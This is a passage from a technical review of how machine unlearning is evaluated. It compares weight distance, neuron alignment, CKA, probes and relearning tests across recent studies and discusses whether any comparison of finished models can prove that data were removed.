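| Loss-free version of the same | 0.0% | 31.56 | 0.0% | 86.77 |

For the ResNet18, distance from the retrained model is nearly useless as a measure of forgetting. It varies by about 2% between methods, while the removed person's recognition rate ranges from 0 to 89%. The model with the smallest distance still identified the person in 29% of photographs. For the ViT, the distances vary widely, but they seem to reflect how far each method moved the weights. The two methods that left the person recognisable are among the three closest to the retrained model.

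When Andreou and colleagues instead removed a random 0.1% of the training photographs, the ResNet18's average distances ranged from 37.7 to 42.1 across methods. The standard deviation across seeds was between 7.9 and 9.1, so distance varied more with the seed than with the method.

In both experiments, the original and retrained models used the same seed, so neuron order can't account for all of the ResNet18's distance. The framework doesn't align the networks or compare retrained models with each other. We therefore don't know whether a distance of 31.5 is large or small for two networks of this kind.

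In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) reject weight distance because a network's neurons can be reordered without changing its function. They compare outputs instead of aligning the networks. They study federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. After they removed one of ten participants from an image classifier, the average KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs was only 0.0023.

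Another of their experiments shows why someone might still want to look at the weights. One participant had planted a backdoor, which worked on 84% of pictures with the trigger. Unlearning that participant's data reduced this to 71%, whereas retraining reduced it to 10%. The unlearned and retrained models had almost the same accuracy on clean pictures, 72.61% and 72.58%.

### How far apart are two retrained models?

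In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) measured the noise floor that the other evaluations lack. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and removed five tree classes, which make up 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. They then repeated the retraining twice with different data orders and compared the resulting models with the first retrained model.

They did this both for training from scratch and for training that starts from a public pretrained model. In the pretrained case, they subtracted the starting weights before comparing, because otherwise the weights that all the models inherited would make any two of them look similar. For the remaining changes Δ, they calculated the relative error

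‖Δ_unlearned − Δ_retrained‖ / ‖Δ_retrained‖

and averaged it over the layers. They also calculated the cosine between the two sets of changes.

| Compared with the retrained model | Pretrained start: relative error | Pretrained start: cosine | From scratch: relative error | From scratch: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other retrained models | 0.718–0.731 | 0.684–0.688 | 1.539–1.669 | 0.005 |
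| Original model, nothing removed | 0.751 | 0.691 | 1.579 | 0.006 |
| Tang and colleagues' method, three versions | 0.750–0.754 | 0.683–0.688 | 1.572–1.577 | 0.006 |
| Random labels | 0.823 | 0.682 | 1.515 | 0.006 |
| SalUn (random labels, changes only selected weights) | 0.908 | 0.684 | 1.547 | 0.006 |

When models are retrained from scratch, the comparison gives no usable information. The weights of two retrained models are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.005. If the two weight vectors were equally long, their relative error would be √2, about 1.41, and differences in length between runs can push the average higher. The original model's relative error falls within the range of the retrained models' errors. The model unlearned with random labels has an error of 1.515, which makes it closer to the retrained model than either of the other retrained models is.

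Tang and colleagues conclude that training runs that start from scratch end in unrelated regions of the loss landscape. Their numbers don't establish this, because they compared the weights position by position without first matching neurons.

When training starts from pretrained weights, the neurons should mostly stay in place, so comparing weights is more meaningful. But the distances leave very little room to detect unlearning. The original model, which still classifies nearly all of its tree pictures correctly, has a relative error of 0.751 from the retrained model. The larger of the two values for other retrained models is 0.731, so learning five classes of trees adds 0.020 to the distance, or less than 3%. By cosine, the original model is slightly closer to the retrained model than the other retrained models are.

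Part of the 0.020 may be unrelated to trees. If both models train for the same number of passes through their data, the original takes about 5% more steps than the retrained model, so its weights may move further. This would affect the relative error more than the cosine, which ignores length.

Two values are also too few to estimate how much the floor varies. If it usually varies by less than 0.01, then 0.751 is outside it and the comparison can detect the trees. In that case, all three versions of Tang and colleagues' method fail, as does the original model, even though one version classified only about 0.1% of the deleted pictures correctly, averaged over trees and two other groups of classes. If the floor varies more, the comparison can't distinguish any of these models from a retrained one. Either way, the comparison gives almost the same score to a model that still recognises trees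 and one that no longer does.

Outputs separated the methods better. For training from scratch, the KL divergence from the retrained model on the deleted pictures was 2.89 for the best version of Tang and colleagues' method and 5.20 for random labels. However, Tang and colleagues don't report the divergence between two retrained models, so the outputs have no noise floor either.

### Different starting weights are the main obstacle

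The closest evidence on what alignment could contribute comes from research on privacy attacks. *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues, 2023) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. Here the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the target model, using training data the attacker knows. A classifier learns from the shadow models how activations or gradients differ between members and non-members of the training data, and the attacker then applies it to the target. If the target's neurons are in a different order from the shadow models', the signals the classifier learned to use appear in different positions in its input.

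Cretu and colleagues varied one part of training at a time to find out what causes the mismatch. Their networks had two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, a layer of 500 neurons and an output layer. They trained each network on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the distance between the target's weights and those of other networks.

| How the other network differs from the target | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
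|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch order only | 3.42 | 8.88 | 21.51 | 6.62 |
| Batch order, dropout and all training pictures | 5.17 | 11.46 | 24.92 | 7.55 |
| Starting weights, batch order and dropout | 12.05 | 16.30 | 30.53 | 12.65 |
| Everything | 12.44 | 16.56 | 30.98 | 12.87 |
| Everything, after matching from the input upwards | 8.87 | 14.19 | 29.35 | 11.01 |
| Everything, after matching from the output downwards | 10.80 | 14.98 | 30.37 | 5.71 |

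Different starting weights are the main cause of the distance. They put the first layer about 12 away from the target's, roughly as far as randomly shuffling the target's own filters would (11.81). When the two networks start from the same weights, the distance is only 5.17, even though they share no training images.

The table also shows that the distance between separate runs reveals little about their training data. In the two rows with different starting weights and no matching, the networks share either all their training pictures or none. Replacing the entire training set adds between 0.2 and 0.5 to each layer's distance, about as much as the distances vary from one shadow model to the next. This distance therefore has little chance of detecting the removal of a few pictures.

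Cretu and colleagues got a similar result with photographs of faces. They trained a target network to recognise smiles using only pictures of older people. Shadow models that also trained on older people were about as far from the target as those that trained mostly on younger people.

### How much does matching recover?

Cretu and colleagues tried several ways of matching neurons. The versions in the table make one pass through the layers, comparing incoming weights if they go up or outgoing weights if they go down. Matching by activations gave similar results in the first three layers. Sorting the neurons by the sum of their incoming weights, a simple canonical form, hardly helped and left the first layer at 11.51.

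Matching worked well at the ends of the network but poorly in the middle. It reduced the total distance across the four layers from about 39 to about 36, whereas a shared starting point would reduce it to about 29. Most of the remaining distance is in the third layer, which has 625,500 weights. That layer's distance fell by only 5%, although its activations became clearly more similar. Cretu and colleagues attribute this to the layer's size and to errors that accumulate from the layers around it. The weight matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues might reduce the distance further, because it uses incoming and outgoing weights together and makes repeated passes, which mattered a great deal in their tests.

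Matching can also make networks look closer than they are. Matching from the output downwards gives a last-layer distance of 5.71, less than the 6.62 between networks that differ only in batch order. The algorithm has 500 neurons to choose from and compares only ten outgoing weights for each, so it can probably find close matches by chance. Aligned distances are therefore comparable only with others from the same alignment procedure.

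Matching made the attack itself much more successful. Cretu and colleagues measure success by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. With activations from the second-to-last layer of the small network, matching the shadow models raised the AUC from 0.509 to as much as 0.813. An auditor who trained the classifier on the target model itself, and so needed no matching, reached 0.805. In a larger network, VGG16, matching raised the AUC from 0.525 to 0.672.

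Attacks that use gradients depend less on the order of the neurons, probably because members and non-members also differ in the overall size of their gradients. Matching improved the gradient attack from 0.789 to 0.834 in the small network, but helped little or not at all in VGG16. For attacks with access to the weights on CIFAR-10, Cretu and colleagues report that matching increased the true positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) by 4.5% at a false positive rate of 1% (one non-member in a hundred wrongly identified as a member).

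So individual training examples leave traces that are recognisable across separate runs once the neurons correspond. But the attack finds these traces by feeding in the example and looking for a pattern the attack has learned, whereas weight distance adds up every difference between the networks. These networks also memorised a lot, which makes membership easier to detect. The small one classified 99.9% of its training pictures correctly but only 67.5% of new ones.

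No published study appears to align unlearned and retrained models before measuring the distance between their weights. Cretu and colleagues report aligned distances only for networks trained on different pictures. To see whether matching makes the effect of the data visible, you would also need the aligned distance between networks trained on the same pictures.

### When do the neurons need matching?

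Whether you need alignment depends on where the two models started:

- An unlearned model and its original don't normally need it. Their distance shows how far the unlearning method moved the weights, but not whether it moved them in the right direction.
- An unlearned model and a model retrained from new random weights do need it.
- If the retrained model starts from the same pretrained weights as the original, or from the same random ones, most neurons should stay in place. You can check this with the position test that Zhu and colleagues use for common ancestry.

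A shared start can make a test based on a noise floor too easy to pass. Suppose an inspector retrains once with the original model's seed and compares the unlearned model with the result, but sets the floor using the distance between retrained models with different seeds. In the first layer of Cretu and colleagues' networks, models with the same start were 5.17 apart even with entirely different training data, while models with different starts were 12.05 apart with the same data. Almost any unlearned model would therefore pass, even one from which nothing had been removed. The retrained models that define the floor must be related to each other in the same way as the unlearned model is related to them.

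### What would a valid test look like?

A test based on aligned weight distance would need the following steps:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the matching algorithm, the symmetries it may use, the treatment of scale and the distance formula. Scale matters especially for the many image classifiers that use batch normalisation.
2. Train several retrained models that differ only in their randomness, for the same number of steps as the original.
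3. Align every pair of retrained models directly and measure the distances. Their average and spread give the noise floor. Aligning all the models to one of them instead could inflate the floor.
4. Align the original model with each retrained model by the same rule. Its distances must lie clearly above the floor. If they don't, the test can't detect the forget set even when all of its influence is still there, and the result for the unlearned model means nothing.
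5. If the original fails as it should, measure the unlearned model in the same way. It passes if its distances are indistinguishable from the floor.

*AI Engram* (2026) already does something like the noise-floor step for other measures. It compares retrained models with different seeds on CKA and on a score that combines several accuracies, so even a retrained model falls short of a perfect score. It also compares the original model across seeds.

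Five retrained models give ten pairwise distances, but these aren't independent, because each model appears in four of them. A cleaner method is to group the unlearned model with the retrained ones, calculate each model's average distance to the rest, and see where the unlearned model ranks. If it were another retrained model, each rank would be equally likely. With five retrained models, it would have the largest average distance one time in six by chance. You need 19 retrained models to bring this down to one in 20.

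The control in step 4 checks whether the test can tell the original model from a retrained one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the aligned distances between retrained models average 40.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The unlearned model's average distance from the retrained models is 40.3, only 0.6 standard deviations above the floor, which alone would suggest that the unlearning worked. But the original model, from which nothing has been removed, is at 40.4, or 0.8 standard deviations above the floor. The test has no power to distinguish the original model from a retrained one, so the unlearned model's result is no evidence that the unlearning worked.

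Such an outcome is likely because of how distances combine. Imagine that each retrained model sits at a common average position plus a random offset of its own. In a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, independent offsets are almost perpendicular to each other, so their squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. If the forget set shifts the average position by δ, in a direction unrelated to the offsets, the original's distance from a retrained model is

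√(floor² + δ²)

In the example, δ² = 40.4² − 40.0² = 32.2, so δ is about 5.7. The forget set moved the weights by a seventh of the floor but increased the distance by only 1%. If better alignment or a shared start lowered the floor to 15, the same shift would raise the distance to 16.0. With an unchanged standard deviation of 0.5, the original's distance would then be two standard deviations above the floor. Matching neurons could therefore help by reducing the random part of the distance, which would make the effect of the data easier to detect.

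Passing the control shows only that the test can detect the forget set's full influence. An unlearning method might remove 80% of that influence and leave a remainder too small for the test to detect. To find out how small an influence the test can detect, you could train more models on the retain set plus a tenth or a half of the forget set and see which ones the test detects. A failure is ambiguous too, because an unlearned model may be far from the retrained ones only because the method added extra training steps. It is a separate question whether even a clear pass could prove that the data are gone.

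It might work better to measure only how far the unlearned model lies along the direction in which the forget set moves the weights. You could estimate this direction from several aligned models trained with the forget set and several trained without it. Random differences in all other directions would then not count. The attack of Cretu and colleagues similarly gains sensitivity by learning which differences matter.

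All of these tests require many retrained models. Thudi and colleagues object that if you have even one, you could use it and skip the unlearning. The tests therefore make most sense for validating an unlearning method on networks small enough to retrain many times. Someone who then applies the method to a large model has to assume that it works equally well there.

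## Do unlearned models share the internal features of retrained ones?

Weight distance counts every difference between two networks' weights, including those that barely affect what either network does. Comparing activations shows how the networks respond to particular inputs, and some activation measures don't require matching neurons between the networks. Several studies from 2026 use such measures to check whether an unlearned model resembles a retrained one internally.

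Most of these studies delete whole classes rather than individual examples. If every picture of a cat is deleted, the retrained model never answers "cat", so it gets 0% of the deleted pictures (the forget set) right. If a random 1% of the pictures is deleted, the retrained model still recognises most of them because it has learned from similar ones. It is therefore much more like the original model, which makes any leftover influence of the deleted pictures harder to detect.

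### Features as response patterns

In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) compare networks' last hidden layers, whose activations feed the output layer. They run each network on a set of inputs, subtract each neuron's average activation, and use the singular value decomposition to split the resulting table of activations into response patterns, each a list with one number per input. The first pattern captures as much of the layer's variation as a single pattern can, the second captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Each pattern's strength measures how much variation it captures.

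Reordering or rotating the neurons changes neither the patterns nor their strengths, because each pattern has one entry per input, not one per neuron. The patterns and strengths together contain the same information as the centred table of dot products that CKA compares, so rescaling a single neuron can change them.

A pattern that appears in one run may be missing from the next run of the same recipe, so a single retrained model is a poor reference. Dolgova and colleagues instead train 20 models with different seeds and pool the strongest patterns from all of them. They group patterns that correlate strongly with each other, ignoring signs, and treat each group as one feature. (These features are unrelated to those of a sparse autoencoder.)

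To compare two sets of models, they take each feature of the reference set and find the most similar pattern in any model of the other set. If the correlation ρ reaches a threshold γ, there is no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is

√(1 − (ρ/γ)²)

and strong features count for more. Suppose the reference set has two features with strengths 3 and 1, and γ is 0.8. The first feature has a good match, but the best match for the second has a correlation of only 0.48, which gives a penalty of 0.8. The discrepancy is then 0.8/√(3² + 1²), or about 0.25.

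The discrepancy depends on which set of models is the reference. If it is the retrained models, the discrepancy measures which of their features the unlearned models lack, and if it is the unlearned models, which of their features retraining would not have produced. The measure is lenient because a feature counts as recovered if it appears in just one of the 20 models, and once a feature has a good match, a difference in strength does not increase the discrepancy.

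### Equal outputs can separate after one update

Dolgova and colleagues argue that internal differences matter because they can affect how a model behaves after further training. The networks P and Q from the discussion of CKA illustrate this. Both compute x₁ + x₂ when neither input is negative:

P(x) = ⅓·ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

Q(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ⅓·ReLU(3x₂)

At the input (1, 0), P and Q both output 1. Suppose the correct answer is higher, and a training step adds 0.1 times each neuron's activation to that neuron's output weight, leaving all other weights unchanged. P's first neuron has an activation of 3, so its output weight rises from 0.33 to 0.63 and P's output rises to 1.9. Q's first neuron has an activation of 1, so its output weight rises from 1 to 1.1 and Q's output rises only to 1.1.

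In general, suppose that a retrained and an unlearned model give the same outputs on a set of inputs, and that you update both output layers on one of these inputs, x. The gap that opens between their outputs at another input x′ is proportional to

φ_r(x)·φ_r(x′) − φ_u(x)·φ_u(x′)

where φ_r and φ_u are the activations of the retrained and the unlearned model. These are the entries in which the two models' tables of dot products differ. The outputs therefore stay equal after every possible single update only if the tables are identical.

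The result doesn't identify the cause of a difference between the tables. P and Q differ only by rescaling, and neither has undergone unlearning. So two models can diverge under further training even when neither contains any trace of deleted data.

### Deleting data can make retraining learn something new

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which unlearning cannot be treated as removing what the model learned from the forget set and keeping the rest, even when the forget set is an arbitrarily small share of the data.

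Each input consists of a pair of numbers and a shortcut, a number that always has the same sign as the correct label. The product of the pair also has the same sign as the label in the retain set, but always has the opposite sign in the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the product has size 0.01 in the retain set and 0.99 in the forget set. The retain set pulls the network towards using the product with a force of 0.99 · 0.01, and the forget set pulls it away with a force of 0.01 · 0.99. These forces cancel, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut.

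Without the forget set, nothing opposes the product, so the retrained network learns it. The weights involved grow faster as they get larger, so the product eventually becomes much larger than the shortcut. To match this network, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model a feature it never had.

Dolgova and colleagues prove that common unlearning methods have trouble matching the balance between features that retraining produces. With training on random labels for the forget set, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product's approaches (1 − ε)/2ε, where ε is the forget set's share of the data. This limit is 49.5 when ε is 1%, whereas with retraining the ratio approaches zero. Adding ordinary training on the retain set doesn't change the limit. Gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the forget set, does reach the right balance, but it can take almost as long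 as retraining.

The example relies on the deleted 1% of the data contradicting the other 99% with a signal 99 times as large, so that the two balance exactly. Few deletion requests will look like this, but the example proves that removing what came from the deleted data and matching a retrained model are different goals.

### Eight methods compared with retraining

For their main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They deleted one class from each group, or 20% of the data, and then applied eight unlearning methods with 20 seeds each.

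The retrained models lacked some of the original model's features and had about as many new ones. On pictures from the forget set, some unlearned models stayed close to the original. Others moved far from it without getting near the retrained models, and no method closely recovered the retrained features. Most methods did well on the usual output-based checks, so those checks did not detect large internal differences.

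Dolgova and colleagues next tested whether the missing features were useful. They froze each network up to its last hidden layer and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The table shows the discrepancy on flower pictures, with the retrained models as the reference, and the accuracy of the new output layer.

| Model | Retrained features missing | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
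| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original, nothing removed | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning (subtracts the forget set's estimated effect) | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ (raises the loss on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set) | 0.144 | 84.44% |
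| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the discrepancy grows, except for NegGrad+. The model unlearned with random labels is almost 15 percentage points less accurate than the retrained model. But the original model, which has forgotten nothing, comes second in both columns. On flower pictures, the discrepancy therefore measures how much an unlearning method has damaged the network's general abilities, and is a very weak indicator of whether the deleted classes are gone.

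Dolgova and colleagues also ran a second test that addresses deletion more directly. They trained a new output layer for each model on the retain set plus half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. The more a model's features differed from those of the retrained models on forget-set pictures, counting mismatches in both directions, the more its accuracy differed from theirs. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster. Some of the other models scored above the retrained ones and some below, so a mismatch can come from damage as well as from leftover information.

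They edited the SalUn model's activations directly to test whether the mismatch causes these differences. Adding the retrained models' features that it lacked recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a similar task with pet breeds, while adding random features did not. Also removing the surplus features brought the model much closer to the retrained ones in the forget-set test. Removing the same surplus features but adding random ones helped too, though less. These edits are better evidence than a correlation, but they used the retrained models' own features, so some movement towards those models is not surprising.

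### A forgotten class can remain recognisable inside the network

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* examines the last hidden layer with a linear probe. You freeze the network, train a new output layer on the full dataset, including the forget set, and measure its accuracy on the deleted classes. If the accuracy is high, the activations still separate these classes from the others.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on the deleted classes for image classifiers of the ResNet family. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

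| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class deleted | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

With their own output layers, the three unlearned models recognised at most 3.4% of these pictures, but the probe shows that the information was still there. The study got similar results from unlearning methods that changed only the output layer. Training just this layer with random labels left every hidden activation unchanged, yet it reduced accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 class to zero and kept accuracy on the others at 93.4%.

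However, the retrained models also separate the deleted classes, though they were never trained on them. Features learned from dogs, horses and deer help a network tell cats apart. When one CIFAR-100 class was deleted, the probe did better on the retrained model than on the original. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that deleted data have left a trace. It is more informative to measure how far a model's score exceeds the retrained model's. This gap is small or negative for a single CIFAR-100 class but 27 percentage points for random labels on Tiny-ImageNet.

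The study also proposes unlearning methods that make the deleted classes harder to separate by forcing each class's output weights to equal the average activations of that class. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered the probe's accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the retrained model. That may be desirable if the goal is a model that recognises the class poorly, but it is too low to match a model that never saw the data.

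### CKA with several retrained models

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used a group of retrained models to establish a noise floor, which most weight comparisons lack. They deleted one class from CIFAR-10, trained ten ResNet-18 models on the rest with different seeds, and calculated CKA between every pair. On images of the deleted class, the scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. An eleventh retrained model, held out as a check, had an average CKA of 0.80 with the other ten.

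The last column of the table gives the results of a relearning test. Yong and colleagues trained each model further on five pictures of the deleted class and counted how many passes through them it needed to recognise 90% of new pictures of that class.

| Model | Own accuracy on deleted class | CKA on deleted class | CKA on other classes | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 | |
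| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 4–5 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 | Never |

On the deleted class, the original model's CKA of 0.580 is far below the range for retrained models. This comparison passes the control that weight distance failed in Tang and colleagues' models trained from scratch, because it shows the effect of the data across seeds without matching neurons. On the other classes, the original's CKA of 0.916 is just inside the retrained range of 0.914 to 0.936, so CKA on retained data alone would not have detected any remaining influence of the deleted class.

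All seven unlearning methods in the study fell outside the range on the deleted class. Two of them, Amnesiac unlearning and SCRUB (which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set), produced models that were, by this measure, less similar to the retrained models than the original was.

Yong and colleagues also compared how unlearning and retraining each shift the average activations of the original model. On the deleted class, the cosine between the two shifts was between 0.70 and 0.93, so every unlearning method moved the activations in roughly the same direction as retraining. On the other classes, the cosine was much lower, at −0.28 for SCRUB and −0.34 for selective synaptic dampening. The extra retrained model scored 0.96 on the deleted class and 0.54 on the others.

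These cosines are harder to interpret than CKA because they depend on the order of the neurons. Suppose the average activation vectors of three models have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. The shifts from the first model to the other two still have a cosine of 0.5, because both start from the same point. The retrained model's 0.54 on the other classes is close to that. It may mostly reflect the new seed, and there is no reason for an unlearned model to reproduce a change of seed. A method that barely changes the activations on retained data would score badly here, although that is arguably what an unlearning method should do.

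The relearning results only partly fit the CKA scores. Selective synaptic dampening and POUR-D had CKA scores outside the range of the retrained models and relearned the forgotten class faster than any of them. They also kept 77 to 83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36 to 58% for the retrained models. SCRUB relearned the class even faster, but its accuracy on the other classes had dropped to zero by then. Amnesiac unlearning had one of the lowest CKA scores and never relearned the class. Low similarity to a retrained model can therefore mean either that a method left too much information about the class in the network or that it damaged the network.

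*AI Engram* compares unlearned models with the original and the retrained model, again after deleting one class. A good unlearned model should have a high CKA with the retrained model and a low one with the original. The study's own method calculates the part of each weight matrix that responds to the deleted class and subtracts it. In this comparison, its unlearned model came closest to the retrained one.

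Tuning how much to subtract based on the model's outputs can move its internal features further from the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, the best setting raised a score for matching the retrained model's accuracies from 0.930 to 0.984. But a score for how cleanly the deleted class separates from the others inside the network rose from 0.379 to 0.611, while the retrained model's was 0.410. On CIFAR-100, the tuned setting brought the separation score closer to the retrained model's.

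### Deleting single records

Cosma and Finke designed their measures for individual records, which CKA can't assess because it gives one score for a whole set of inputs. For each deleted record, their main measure, M₂, takes the cosine similarity between the unlearned and retrained models' activations in the last hidden layer. It then averages these similarities and subtracts the median similarity for retained records. M₂ is zero when the two models' activations are as similar for deleted records as for retained ones. A negative value suggests that the unlearned model still processes the deleted records differently.

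Cosma and Finke trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, covering subjects such as incomes and medical diagnoses, with ten seeds each. They deleted a random 1, 5 or 10% of the records and applied four unlearning methods. All four methods passed the output checks on average. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and deleted share, significantly in 10 of them.

The differences were tiny, from −0.0008 to −0.0047. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean similarity of retained records instead of the median, the sign reversed in 5 of the 12 combinations. With a simpler statistical test, the number of significant results fell from 12 to 3. The two researchers justify the median by pointing out that a few retained records match poorly across models and pull the mean down, but a result that depends on this choice is weak evidence of leftover data.

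M₂ also can't compare arbitrary runs. It uses cosine similarity, which compares activations neuron by neuron, so it relies on the original and retrained models sharing a seed.

A second measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. It is based on the similarity between a deleted record's activations and those of the most similar retained record, ranked against the same similarity computed for each retained record. A rank of about 0.5 means that the deleted record is about as close to its nearest retained neighbour as a typical retained record is to its own. A rank of 0.94 means that it is closer than 94% of retained records are to theirs, which Cosma and Finke interpret as a sign of memorisation.

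The signal was strongest in a network trained to classify faces by gender. In the original model, pictures of the people chosen for deletion had an average rank of 0.94 when they made up 1% of the data and 0.73 when they made up 10%. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left the ranks between 0.70 and 0.91. SCRUB lowered them to 0.24 in the 1% case, so the pictures stood out for being unusually far from the rest.

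M₄ has no built-in noise floor, and 0.5 is not always the right target. On some of the tabular datasets, retrained models deviated from 0.5 about as much as unlearned ones did. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the original model already scored about 0.5 before any unlearning, so M₄ could not have shown whether unlearning had worked.

### Deleted examples can return without being shown again

Measures of internal similarity do not show whether the deleted data could affect the model's behaviour again. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this for single examples in image classifiers. After unlearning, the models classified about 50% of the forget set correctly, the same as a retrained model. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on only the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for a wide range of unlearning methods, but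 the retrained model stayed at 50%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave traces of individual examples. The further training contained none of the deleted examples, so the models could not have learned the missing answers from it. The retrained model received the same further training, which rules out the possibility that the answers can be worked out from the retain set alone. The result also doesn't depend on a choice of layer, similarity measure or neuron order.

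Siddiqui and colleagues could predict which unlearned models would resist this recovery from their distance to the original model in weight space and from linear mode connectivity, which is whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the two models' weights. Models that were far from the original and no longer linearly connected to it were more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design methods that push the weights away from the original, and the resulting models resisted relearning better than those produced by earlier methods.

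Weight distance is useful when measured from the original model rather than a retrained one, because the unlearned model's neurons already correspond to the original's unless a dishonest developer has shuffled them. Shuffling would create a large distance and probably a high loss barrier without removing anything, so an inspector who doesn't trust the developer would have to align the two models before measuring.

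Even with an honest developer, distance is only a predictor. The evidence from language models is mixed:

- *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the relation between a model's treatment of forget and retain data predicts resistance better than distance does. In one comparison of attacks, training on a single source of data recovered little, and a mixture of forget and retain data worked best.
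- *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. The more unlearning had changed the model's internal structure for these topics, the more knowledge returned during relearning, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

The second result seems to contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, but part of the correlation arises because some of the 11 versions had hardly changed and had forgotten nothing, so they had nothing to recover. The study warns that a large internal change does not guarantee lasting removal.

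Relearning speed can also mislead, because a network may relearn slowly even when it still has the information. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then on a version with some rules deleted. For a while, the networks could relearn most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network could learn them, and this advantage disappeared only after much longer training. But relearning had already started to slow down while a linear probe could still read the old information almost perfectly. The networks had learned to avoid the deleted rules, and retraining first had to undo this. The simplest rules even took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

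### Does a harmless difference count as failed deletion?

You could object that if an unlearned model always gives the same answers as a retrained one, differences in their hidden activations are irrelevant. Two retrained models also differ internally, and nobody would say that either has failed to forget.

Dolgova and colleagues reply that such differences rarely stay harmless under further training. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons with output weights 1 and 0, so the second neuron doesn't affect the output. On some input, the retrained model's activations are (1, 2) and the unlearned model's are (1, 0), so both output 1. Suppose one training step on the output layer, using an input where the unlearned model's activations are (1, 1), changes the weights to 1.1 and 0.1. On the first input, the retrained activations now give 1.3 and the unlearned ones 1.1. They prove that if the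 outputs still match after updates on sufficiently varied inputs, the activations must already have been the same before the updates.

This version of the argument applies one output layer to both models' activations, so it assumes that their neurons correspond, which may not be true of models trained in separate runs. The earlier result about tables of dot products doesn't need this assumption.

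The reply is convincing for models that someone will train further, including any with public weights and any that a company keeps updating or uses as the starting point for the next deletion request. It is less convincing for a finished model that people can only query. Cosma and Finke acknowledge that they show no exploitable risk for a classifier of this kind, but they warn that services that return a model's internal activations could expose deleted records to membership inference.

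Unlearned and retrained models can later differ in ways that have nothing to do with the deleted data. Someone who asked for their photographs to be removed, for example, has no reason to mind if the model gets worse at recognising flowers. Siddiqui and colleagues made the comparison that matters to this person. They gave an unlearned and a retrained model the same further training, and only the unlearned model recovered knowledge of the deleted data. To use this comparison as a test, an inspector would need several retrained models, because retrained models also differ from one another. Yong and colleagues tried to teach the deleted class to ten of them, and three never reached 90%.

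## Can any comparison of finished models prove that data were removed?

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that even if an unlearned model and a retrained one had identical weights, the match would not prove that the model's owner had left the deleted data out of training. They reasoned that different datasets can lead to the same weights.

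### Different data can give the same weights

A model with a single weight that learns the average of its training data will learn 2 from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the person who supplied the 2 withdraws it, retraining on 1 and 3 gives 2 again. The original and retrained models are identical, so nobody can tell from the weight whether the 2 was in the data.

Something similar can happen in neural networks. A training step depends on a batch only through its average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient change the weights in the same way. If every batch that contained the deleted data could be replaced by one that has the same average gradient but none of those data, then a run without the data could have produced exactly the same model. The model would count as both trained on the data and unlearned, and its owner could claim to have removed the data without changing the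 model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that you can define unlearning only by the algorithm that produced a model, not by its weights.

Aligning the neurons can't solve this problem because the two models are already identical. Anything else computed from the weights, including outputs and activations, is also the same for both.

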